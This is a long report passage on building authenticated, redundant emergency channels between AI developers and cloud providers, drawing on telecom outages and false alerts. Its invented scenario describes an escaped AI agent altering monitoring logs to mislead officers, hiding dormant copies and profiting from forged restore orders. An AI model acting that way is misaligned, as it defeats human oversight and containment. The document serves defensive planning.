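NIST (2026) wants organisations to accelerate their plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography and give priority to high-risk and critical uses, and it remains confident in its standards. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order from June had already required high-value and high-impact systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031.

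The later date for signatures made sense while quantum computers were the only worry. An adversary can record an encrypted message today and read it in ten years, but a signature forged in ten years can't deceive an operator today. If ordinary computers can soon break a signature key, this reason for waiting no longer holds. Valsorda says post-quantum authentication is now needed immediately rather than later.

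An emergency channel should first replace the key it uses to issue certificates, because a single forged certificate could let someone pose as an officer at any developer. Chrome's deadline will not force the channel's operators to replace that key. Hurst notes that the rule doesn't cover private certificate authorities that an organisation has itself added to the browser, and a small closed network of developers, agencies and providers would probably use one. Somebody therefore has to check the channel's keys and set a date for replacing them.

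The size of the new signatures matters for a phone alert but matters little for a request to a cloud provider, where the harder problem is old equipment. Garrett points out that most security chips more than a couple of years old can handle only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Until a new chip arrives, an officer whose key is stored in an old one must choose between a weak key in hardware and a strong key on a disk. He argues that the weak key may still be safer if breaking it costs more than extracting it from the chip. The public can't currently compare those costs.

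As with phone alerts, a forger could leave out the new signature as long as recipients accept messages without it. The provider therefore needs to set a date after which it rejects requests without a post-quantum signature, and a telephone procedure for small developers who miss the date. Until then, it could ask for both kinds of signature, so that a forger has to break both.

Requiring both would also help if someone finds a flaw in a new algorithm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used AI in July 2026 to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK is not one of NIST's finished standards, and the attack affected no system in use. But an emergency channel should be able to change its algorithms again without rebuilding the whole system.

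### Shared keys and paper codes as a fallback

Message codes made with a shared secret key rest on different mathematics from elliptic curves and RSA. The older methods that NSA tells operators to look for, as Valsorda quotes them, are all public-key methods, which use key pairs. Nothing in the public statements suggests a problem with shared-key codes. In July Anthropic also reported a better attack on AES, the most common shared-key cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. A paper list of truly random codes doesn't depend on any mathematics, and it works when the computers are off.

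How the secret reaches the other party matters as much as its strength. If the developer sent a shared key over an ordinary encrypted connection, an adversary who recorded the traffic might later recover the key. Staff should hand over keys and code sheets in person, or send them by courier in packaging that shows if someone has opened it.

Managing shared secrets takes a lot of work. If 30 organisations each want a separate secret with every other, they need 30 × 29 ÷ 2, or 435 secrets. With a central desk, perhaps at CISA, they need only 30, but a thief who broke into that desk could impersonate everyone. The sheets listing the secrets also have to be kept where the night shift can get them but cleaners and cameras can't see them.

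People are bad at looking after codes they almost never use. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoirs that the White House lost the president's card of nuclear authentication codes around 2000. Nobody outside the White House found out for months, because aides assured the official who came to check that the president had it with him. An AI company would probably be no more careful with its code sheet unless someone insisted on seeing it. A short monthly call in which the officer and the operator use up one real code would reveal a missing sheet and give both some practice.

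### Lost and stolen keys

After a key is stolen, recipients have to learn quickly to stop accepting it. The officer who held it can't announce the theft with that key alone, because the thief could use it to sign a message saying the key is still valid. She might use a sealed spare code, or ask the provider to call back. Any one officer should be able to suspend a key. Issuing a new one should require two officers and a call-back, because otherwise a thief could report an officer's key as lost and register his own.

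If keys are easy to suspend, an intruder could suspend every officer's key just before the agent starts to spread. The paper codes should therefore stay valid until someone cancels them separately. The provider should also treat several suspensions within a few minutes as a possible attack and telephone the developer.

Keys take longer to replace when they are stolen from the supplier. In March 2011 intruders broke into the security company RSA and stole information about its SecurID tokens, about 40 million of which were in use. Attackers then used that information to try to break into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and in June RSA offered to replace customers' tokens. An emergency channel whose members all buy the same token needs spare codes from another source to use during the weeks it would take to replace the tokens.

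### Genuine messages from deceived or threatened people

A valid signature shows that somebody used the officer's key on exactly this message, but the officer may still be wrong or acting under threat. Some alarm systems have a duress code, which looks normal to an attacker but alerts the recipient to the threat. If the duty officer used one while asking the provider to reopen the accounts, the operator would confirm the request, leave the accounts frozen and call the police. Staff need to practise this, since a frightened or tired person can easily give the wrong code.

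Deception is more likely than coercion in an AI incident, and requiring more signatures may not protect against it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had tampered with the web page that the approvers used, so each approver saw a routine transaction but used their own genuine key to sign a different one.

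An agent with access to the developer's monitoring system could mislead the officers in the same way. It might alter the logs to point to a hospital's account, and the duty officer and the head of security would both sign a valid request to suspend it. The second officer should therefore read the account numbers on a separate device and check evidence from a different source. The provider's own records are one such source. If they show that one of the accounts belongs to a hospital that has paid its bills for six years and is doing nothing unusual tonight, the operator should call the developer back before freezing the account.

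## How many routes are enough, and when do backups fail together?

The developer and the cloud providers need more than one route between them, because a correctly signed request is useless if it never arrives. Extra routes help only if they don't all fail together. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate routes at once, and organisations often discover the fault only when it happens.

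The developer's emergency plan might list three routes: company chat, desk phones and the staff's work mobiles. The chat and desk phones both use the office internet connection, so one cut cable would disable both. A second connection from another supplier may run through the same trench. All three also depend on the company's central login system, and an intruder with administrator rights there could close the chat accounts, redirect the desk phones and lock the mobiles remotely. All three need electricity too. Many mobile towers have batteries that last only a few hours, and during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, coverage faded as they ran down.

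A messaging app from outside the company may not be a separate route either. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business interrupted Signal, which US officials had reportedly fallen back on during the SolarWinds intrusion. If one of the two cloud providers in the invented case hosted the responders' messaging app, shutting down part of that provider's cloud might cut off the people who had asked for the shutdown.

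### The Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, deleted a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade. The resulting flood of data crashed the network's core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator.

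Rogers' mobile and fixed-line networks shared that core, so customers who used Rogers for both lost both services. A spare phone from Fido or Chatr would not have helped, because those are Rogers brands. Many customers could not call 911. Some newer phones switch to another company's network for an emergency call, but most phones stayed connected to Rogers because its towers were still transmitting, even though its network could not complete the call. Rogers also could not deliver public alerts to its mobile customers.

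Like its customers, Rogers's repair team lost service. Engineers normally reached the equipment through a management network that depended on the failed core, so Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, and did not tell the companies that run the 911 network about the outage until almost four hours after it began.

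Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many large carriers make the same trade-off between cost and performance. Rogers has since given its response staff backup phones on other networks. It told the regulator in July 2025 that it had carried out all of the review's recommendations, according to a later letter on the CRTC's *General Information* page about the outage. An AI developer could also give its response staff backup phones for a few dollars a month, as long as it checks who owns the network each brand uses.

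### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It affected less than 1% of Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), but some of these were in emergency call centres. In Phoenix and Portland the phones worked but the dispatch computers did not, so staff wrote down callers' details by hand. Firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. In Alaska, and in one Ohio city, people had to call alternative numbers because 911 was not working properly.

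Alaska's state troopers reported the problem solved just before 04:30, and the Arizona dispatchers got their system back shortly before 08:00, according to *9-1-1 Dispatch Centers in Ariz., Alaska Disrupted by Global IT Outage*. The damage could have been much wider, since Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's website listed 41 US states as customers. But the National Sheriffs' Association's *Sheriffs Guidance on 911 Service Outages* (2024), issued the same day, said that fewer than five agencies had reported outages and that all of them were still responding to calls. Where the phones worked, paper cards were a good backup because a software update couldn't disable them.

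Two emergency terminals from different makers count as one route if they run the same security software. The operator could update the backup terminal a few days after the main one, so that a bad update would disable only one of them. But the backup would then go without security fixes for those days, which matters if an AI agent is trying to break in.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose each of two routes is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are out together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or 53 minutes a year. But suppose a tenth of each route's downtime comes from a fault that disables both. That shared fault puts both out 0.1% of the time, and their independent failures overlap for about another 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%). Both routes are then out about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year.

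If *p* is each route's chance of failing and *β* is the share of failures that hit every route, the chance that all *n* routes fail is roughly *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ. Adding routes with the same shared fault shrinks only the second term. A third such route cuts the nine and a half hours when both routes are down to 8.8, which hardly justifies its cost, while a third route that shares no faults with the other two cuts them to about six minutes.

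These percentages are all illustrative, and they probably overstate the channel's reliability because they leave out any link between outages and the emergency. In the invented case, whoever controls the cloud accounts may also be disrupting the company's network, so the routes are most likely to fail when the staff need them.

### One message or two?

More routes also give a forger more ways in. The provider could act on an order that arrives by any one route, or wait until the same order arrives by two. Suppose there are three independent routes, each down 5% of the time, and an intruder who tries to forge an order has a 2% chance of succeeding on each. The next table, also illustrative, gives the results for three rules. Its last two columns instead assume that a tenth of the outages and a tenth of the successful forgeries affect all three routes at once.

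| Rule | Genuine order fails | Forged order succeeds | Genuine order fails, with shared faults | Forged order succeeds, with shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one message is enough | 0.0125% | 5.9% | 0.51% | 5.5% |
| Two must match | 0.73% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.30% |
| All three must match | 14% | 0.0008% | 13% | 0.20% |

With three independent routes, requiring two messages instead of one makes a forgery about 50 times less likely to succeed, but a genuine order about 58 times more likely to fail. Requiring all three is impractical because one genuine order in seven would fail. Faults shared between routes increase the lowest probabilities most. They make a genuine order about 40 times more likely to fail when one message is enough, and a forgery about 250 times more likely to succeed when all three are required.

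The right rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If genuine orders and attempted forgeries are equally common, the one-message rule is better only when missing a genuine order does at least eight times as much harm as obeying a forged one. A one-hour freeze probably meets that test, but reopening the accounts does not, because a forged all-clear would do far more harm than a delayed one.

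Waiting for two messages also helps an intruder who only wants to cause delay, because they can then stop a genuine order by blocking two of the three routes instead of all three. This is another reason to freeze the accounts on the first valid message and ask for the second afterwards.

### When the majority is wrong

Matching messages are good evidence only if they come from different sources. The 8 July 2026 outage at Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, shows what happens when they don't. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026) traces it to the servers that supply the time to the rest of the mobile network.

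Telstra had arranged its time servers in layers, each taking the time from the layer above, with Australia's national measurement institute at the top. A change in 2020 let them take the time from any server they could find, including servers that had got it from them. At 02:50 on 8 July, engineers restarted a server in Melbourne after replacing some hardware. A satellite-navigation card inside it lacked an important update and began to give a date in 2006. Other servers copied the date and passed it on. Once most of the available sources gave the 2006 date, equipment across the network accepted it.

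The fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions at its peak, and engineers fixed it by 16:00, according to Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved*. A related fault then affected calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* reports that this second fault lasted until late the next morning and gave 611 callers an error message, although their phones may then have tried another network.

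The same mistake is easy to make with people. Suppose the night operator gets an email from the developer and then a call from CISA, both asking for the same account to be closed. If CISA's officer is only repeating what she read in that email, the operator has one source. Everyone who contacts the operator should therefore say where their information came from, and the operator should count sources instead of messages.

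Signed orders also depend on clocks. If an operator's computer has its clock wrongly set to 2006, it may reject every genuine order because of the order's date, whichever route the order arrives by. The operator needs a manual procedure for this, such as checking the computer's time with the caller and against a wall clock.

Staff can be a common cause of failure too. Telstra's two main timing engineers had worked on the planned change and were on mandatory rest by the time anyone understood its effects. Other support staff could not find records of the change or whom to contact. Technology Audit Partners recommended that Telstra list its "sovereign functions". Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* defines these as functions so critical that their failure could cause a network-wide outage. For an emergency channel, the list would probably include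 the clocks, the login system, the contact list and the few people who know how everything works.

### Comparing the routes

No single route is best on every count, so it makes sense to combine routes with different weaknesses.

| Route | Speed | Capacity | Depends on | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority calls on public networks | Seconds | One conversation | The phone network and its power | A call-back to a listed number, or a code |
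| Satellite phone or terminal | Minutes | From a call to large files | A clear view of the sky, the operator's software and often its ground stations | As for an ordinary call or message |
| High-frequency radio | Minutes, in good conditions | Speech or short texts | Trained operators, aerials and the upper atmosphere | Codes read aloud, since a voice proves little |
| Dedicated terminal | Seconds | Speech and documents | Its line, power and software | Easy with keys installed in advance, but someone else may be sitting at it |
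| Courier | Usually hours | Any amount of data | Roads and a driver | Signed papers, and a courier whom the recipient expects |
| Liaison staff on site | Immediate | Full discussion | Somebody on every shift, with a route back to their own employer | Easy, because colleagues know them |

Priority calling moves an official's call ahead of others when the network is crowded. CISA runs the US schemes, which are open to government staff and to some private organisations with emergency duties. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the calls travel over commercial networks, so priority doesn't help when the network is down. A network reserved for responders may have the same weakness. When a faulty update disabled AT&T's mobile network in February 2024, users of FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, also lost service because FirstNet runs on AT&T's equipment.

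Satellite links avoid local cables and towers, and Xona Partners recommended them as backup connections for remote sites. But a single fault can disable many satellite links at once. In July 2025, a software failure interrupted Starlink, the largest satellite internet service, worldwide for about two and a half hours. A satellite terminal also doesn't protect against an intruder if it feeds the company's usual network.

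High-frequency radio depends least on other people's equipment, because the signal bounces off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres without any cable, tower or satellite. Sending messages this way is slow, and reception varies with the time of day and the sun's activity. Anyone with a suitable receiver can listen, so the sender and receiver need encryption or agreed code words to keep the accounts secret.

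Dedicated terminals and liaison staff are the easiest to authenticate but expensive for the number of calls they would handle. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A government might place liaison staff at the three or four largest developers during a crisis, but it is unlikely to place them at every cloud provider in normal times.

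### What CISA recommends

CISA's strongest advice on this subject comes from CI Fortify, a programme it launched in May 2026 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. CISA advises them to assume that in a conflict, telecommunications, the internet and outside suppliers will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access, according to Route Fifty's *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts* (2026). CISA also advises them to prepare to run in isolation for weeks to months, as TechInformed reports in *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It wants suppliers to look for contracts and licences that would hinder isolation. For example, a backup terminal that has to check its software licence online might stop working when its owner disconnects from the internet.

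Although the programme isn't about AI, both assumptions fit the invented case. The developer's staff can't rely on their usual network at 02:10, and an intruder may already be inside it.

In September 2026 CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published broader advice for companies whose services fail. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026) tells them to set up backup communications for when the main systems are degraded or compromised, and to test them regularly. Its examples include backup email, text messages, phone trees (lists in which each person calls the next few), radios and conference lines, but it doesn't warn that several of these could share one phone network. Rogers staff could have had text messages, a phone tree and a conference line, and still have lost all three when the core network failed.

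*Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, who works in security at Suzu Labs. He begins his exercises for clients by taking away their email, chat and status page, and finds that most organisations "completely fall apart" at that point. Such an exercise is a better test than asking whether a backup exists.

For 90 minutes on 1 March 2024, a software fault forced Telstra's operators for Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, to transfer callers to the emergency services by hand. Telstra had stored the wrong backup numbers for eight of those services, and 148 transfers failed, according to iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed*. One man died of a cardiac arrest during the outage. Dialling each backup number once a month would probably have revealed the errors.

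The second failure began around midnight on 18 September 2025, when a change to the network of Optus, another phone company, blocked more than 600 emergency calls. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* links the failure to three deaths. Optus telephoned Telstra's Triple Zero team that afternoon and said it would follow up by email. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that the email did not arrive because someone had mistyped the address. The second route worked as it should, since the call revealed that the email was missing. But no number of routes could have corrected Optus's own error when it first told the government that the outage had affected up to ten calls.

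### Authenticated radio

Radio is the obvious candidate for a route that shares nothing with the internet. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby proposes that governments write crisis protocols around authenticated, analogue methods such as radio. He also wants them to register trusted senders and message templates in advance, so that warnings can still reach citizens when systems are unstable.

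The first proposal is sound if planners give authentication as much attention as analogue radio. Analogue radio is harder for an AI agent to reach from the internet, but messages sent over it are no harder to forge. Anyone with a transmitter can speak on it, even in a copied voice, and in 2017 a false radio command set off the emergency sirens in Dallas. The operators would still need paper codes and a serial number for each message.

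Registered templates would help on any slow route. If the sender and recipient both have a printed list where "template 4" means "suspend these accounts, delete nothing", the sender needs to send only the template number, the accounts, the time and a code. Shorter messages get through poor reception more easily and leave less to mishear.

### When the response cuts the line

In an AI emergency, responders may deliberately disable their own communication routes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists network shutdowns among the measures for containing an AI that works against its operators, and power cuts for the worst cases. A network shutdown would cut off most phones, and a power cut would disable nearly everything without its own generator.

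Before anyone switches off a network, the responders have to agree which route they will use to talk afterwards, when they will listen, and who can end the shutdown. Fixed listening times save batteries and make a missed contact easy to notice. The order to restore the network may be the hardest message to deliver, because it has to be sent while the network is still off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when the restrictions end. A forged order to restore service would then be very valuable to the AI, so this order should require two messages from different sources, even if that keeps the network off for another hour.

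### Routes for the invented case

The developer's duty officer should start with a mobile phone that has never been connected to the company's systems and uses a different carrier from the staff's work phones. She keeps it in a locked box with a charger, a printed contact list and her code sheet. She uses it at about 02:15 to call CISA, with priority calling if the company has enrolled.

Her signed request to the cloud provider at 02:24 needs a data connection. She can send it from a dedicated laptop through a small satellite terminal outside the building, with her signing key on its own hardware token. The phone and the laptop then share no network or secret, so an intruder who steals the code sheet still can't sign the request. Both still depend on the duty officer, so a second person should know where the box is and how to use everything in it.

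The third route is a colleague in a car with a printed, signed copy of the request. Slow routes like this one have to start early. If the provider's nearest staffed site is 40 minutes away, a driver who leaves at 02:30 arrives at 03:10 and can turn back if the provider acknowledges the request. If he waits until both other routes have failed, he may arrive after 04:00. For a provider on another continent, high-frequency radio to a government station could replace the driver.

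Three routes are probably enough here if the third shares nothing with the first two. A fourth would be one more thing to charge, test and guard. Under the one-message rule, it would also raise the forger's chance of success from 5.9% to 7.8%.

The cloud provider also has to check its own communication systems. If its paging system runs in the same part of the cloud as the suspect accounts, a shutdown could prevent it from paging its own engineers. The night desk needs at least one telephone that doesn't depend on the provider's cloud.

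The developer's staff should not discuss the emergency in the company's chat, but they should keep sending ordinary messages there, since a sudden silence might warn whoever is reading. CISA similarly advises companies not to release details that could make an attacker change tactics before the response is complete.

If the phone and the satellite link fail within minutes of each other, the officer should send the driver at once, but she shouldn't report an attack on that evidence alone. In November 2025, Cloudflare's status page went down during a large outage of the internet company's network. The page ran on separate systems and the timing was a coincidence, but it led some of Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack.

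## How do false alarms happen, and how sure must one be before raising one?

A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist. Some are forged, but the best-documented one came from an official who apparently believed the danger was real. On 13 January 2018, he sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii saying that a ballistic missile was on its way.

### Hawaii, 8:05 to 8:45

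The state's emergency agency had spent months practising for a missile attack. Each drill began with a mock call from US Pacific Command, the region's military headquarters, and ended with a test message that went no further than FEMA's gateway. The night shift ran one that morning without trouble. The night supervisor then decided to run another at the 8:00 shift change, without warning the officers, because a real attack would be hard to handle then. The day supervisor learned of it only minutes before, thought it was for the departing shift, and was not in the room to supervise. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the FCC, reconstructs what followed.

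| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor calls the day shift, posing as Pacific Command, and plays a recording. It begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contains "this is not a drill" |
| 8:07 | One of the three officers listening picks the live missile alert from a menu and clicks "yes" to confirm |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds the alarm, and the room learns that the alert is public |
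| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The director confirms with Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:13 | Staff start calling county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public jam the agency's lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts it. He could not do so earlier because he didn't know his Twitter password |
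| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA on the second attempt and agree within 45 seconds on the type of message to use |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and writes the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The error and the delay had different causes. The officer later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He refused to speak to the investigators, so they could not judge whether he really believed a missile was coming. The recording did not follow the agency's script. The software offered live and test alerts in the same menu, with the same login and the same question, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" That question would not stop someone who wrongly believed the alert was needed. His two colleagues had understood that it was an exercise, so a rule requiring one of them to approve the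 alert would have stopped it, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis's (2018) testimony to a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf.

After the false Hawaii missile alert, the agency took two minutes to discover the mistake and another 36 to correct it over the same system. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but it did not remove the alert from anyone's phone or tell people it was false. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no prepared correction and had to work out what type of message to send. Its staff also had access to priority calling, but none reported using it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

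The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. The two problems need different safeguards, and Hawaii has since adopted both: a second officer's approval to prevent false alerts, and a prepared correction to retract them quickly. Two years later, a duty officer in Ontario mistakenly sent an alert about a nuclear power plant, and the province took 108 minutes to correct it, even longer than Hawaii had taken, according to Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*.

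### Los Angeles, January 2025

A second officer checking the same screen would probably not have prevented the next large false alert. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, the county meant to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire but sent it to nearly 10 million people. The software had failed to upload the outline of the area, probably because of a network fault, and displayed no warning that the outline was missing, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). The staff had targeted the message correctly, and Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of nothing on the screen that should have alerted them.

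The software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The warning is based on what the system will do, whatever the officer intends. A cloud provider's software could similarly display how many customers will lose service before its operator confirms a freeze. If the duty officer asked for two accounts to be frozen and the screen shows 4,000 customers, the operator would know there had been a mistake.

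The county cancelled its alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later, but old alerts kept arriving on some phones in the following days. The first explanation was that phone equipment had stored the alerts and sent them when its power returned. Garcia's office later blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates so that people can at least see when an alert is old.

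### Warnings that come too late

Officials have also caused deaths by waiting. On 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and more than 100 people died. The National Weather Service sent a flash flood warning to phones at 01:14. By 03:00 callers had overwhelmed the two emergency dispatchers on duty, and at 04:03 the weather service issued its most severe kind of flood alert. The county's top official, its sheriff and its emergency manager were all asleep until at least 04:20. At about 05:00 the county sent a message through a local system, which reached only people who had signed up. It never used the federal system, through which it could have told everyone along the river to leave.

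ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed that night and found at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which local officials sent federal alerts only once people were in deadly danger, or not at all. Reviews exist for 11 of these, and nine blamed poor training or planning. Art Botterell, a retired Californian emergency official, told ProPublica that the most common failure of warning systems is "failure to initiate warnings in the first place".

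When Hurricane Helene approached Yancey County, North Carolina, in 2024, the emergency manager hesitated and sent no alert, partly because he feared a false alarm. He had once sent an alert that spilled into neighbouring areas, and an angry colleague had called him about it. Eleven people died in the county during the hurricane. In Tennessee in 2016, officials discussed an evacuation order for 15 minutes while a wildfire approached. The power and mobile service then failed, and many people in the fire's path could no longer receive the order.

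The Los Angeles fires began in the same week as the county's false alert. At that point, only four staff members had been trained to use the new alert software the county had contracted for in November, Michigan Public (2025) reported. McChrystal Group's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review* found a series of weaknesses, including unclear procedures and gaps in decision-making authority, rather than a single point of failure.

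### Do people stop listening?

Emergency managers worry that people who have heard several false alarms will ignore a real one. Tornado warnings are the best test of this, because about 74% of American ones were false over a five-year period. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. The estimate implies that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking any action by about 18%. Yet people barely noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, and a county's actual rate did not predict the rating. The researchers urged significant caution about their result.

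In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter use casualty data instead of surveys to test whether tornadoes hurt more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. Trainor and colleagues report that earlier work by the pair linked high local false alarm rates to a 29% to 40% higher likelihood of casualties.

Other researchers found no such effect, or a different one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region, found instead that people who believed false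 alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, although their beliefs were unrelated to the actual rate. The effect was weaker among those who felt relieved or pleased when a flood did not come.

On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people inside and outside the alerted area. Most still intended to follow earthquake warnings, though they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. But this was the system's first public alert, so the survey offers little evidence of how people would respond after repeated false alerts. In Carnation, a town in Washington State with a history of false dam sirens,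 a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the siren was real.

The American and Japanese surveys are inconclusive, because places with many false alarms also differ in housing, wealth and weather. The effect on the public is probably real but too small to justify withholding a warning when lives are at stake. People can also opt out of alerts, and *18 myths about public warning systems* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which up to 29.5% of US adults had opted out of at least one type of phone alert. It exaggerates in treating these people as unreachable, because someone who has switched off one type may still receive the others.

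An emergency channel for AI incidents will mostly carry messages to professionals, for whom the evidence on false alarms is more worrying. Engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, so that they miss as few real dangers as possible. Most alarms are then false, and operators trust them less and respond more slowly, according to the research summarised in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. If a provider's night staff have frozen accounts in response to four false alarms this year, they will probably take longer to act on a fifth request.

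### When to act

Suppose the duty officer thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent really has escaped. If she acts and it has, she averts a loss L. If she acts and it hasn't, she causes a cost C. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as

*p* > C/(C + L)

How sure she must be depends on the step she is considering. The amounts below are invented. L is the additional loss each step would prevent beyond what the steps above it prevent.

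| Step | C, if the alarm is false | L, if it is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and call CISA | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Freeze two accounts for an hour | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Suspend them for a day | $500,000 | $2 million | 20% |
| Shut down part of a data centre | $30 million | $10 million | 75% |

C should include lost credibility as well as the immediate damage, because a false request may make the provider slower to respond next time.

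L is easier to get wrong. It is only the loss that this particular step would avert. If the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, closing the data centre may avert very little of the harm it could do. An escaped AI could in theory do almost unlimited harm, and an officer who entered all of that harm as L would conclude that the slightest suspicion justified shutting down everything.

L also depends on how long a check would take. Suppose a colleague could confirm or dismiss the alarm in ten minutes, and waiting that long would allow only $100,000 more damage. The officer is now choosing between freezing immediately and freezing after the check, and the threshold for freezing immediately rises from 1% to 17%. At 02:10 the officer seldom knows how fast the agent is moving, which is a reason to freeze before checking.

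### One alarm or two

When real incidents are rare, most of the alarms from an accurate monitor can be false. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real incident, and the monitor detects 95% of real incidents but raises an alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. So the chance that any one alarm is real is 95/(95 + 999), or about 9%.

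A second monitor that is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would also go off for about 90 of the 95 real incidents but only 10 of the 999 false alarms. When both go off, the chance of a real incident is therefore about 90%. If only the first goes off, the chance falls to 0.5%.

With the amounts in the table, one alarm at 9% is enough to justify calling CISA and freezing the accounts for an hour. It isn't enough to justify a day's suspension, let alone a shutdown, but two independent alarms justify both. The officer can start the cheap, reversible steps at once and use the hour to look for a second source.

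Two monitors are rarely independent, however. If both use the same logs, an approved test that sets off one will often set off the other. The chance that two alarms indicate a real incident then depends on how often the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second.

| Share of false alarms that also set off the second monitor | Chance of a real incident after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
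| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% (in effect, the same monitor twice) | 9% |

The cloud provider's records are therefore a better second source than another monitor on the same logs. Public health offers some evidence that combining sources helps. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* compared ways of predicting COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties. A method that combined several sources produced 110 false alarms. Searches for "How long does covid last?" produced 374, and a naive method produced 617.

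The hardest number to estimate is how common real incidents are. One alarm would mean a 49% chance of a real incident if incidents were ten times as common as in the example, and a 1% chance if they were ten times rarer. When the danger is rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculated that, even if attacks happened roughly once a year, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy donors would produce 139,000 false alarms a year and about four true detections.

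Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 AI agent test runs allows a rough estimate. If three of those runs were real breaches, the monitor in the example would have caught them but also raised about 1,410 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 500 would have been real. Officials would stop answering calls if nearly all of them were false alarms, so the company's staff have to dismiss almost all of the monitor's alarms before anyone makes a call.

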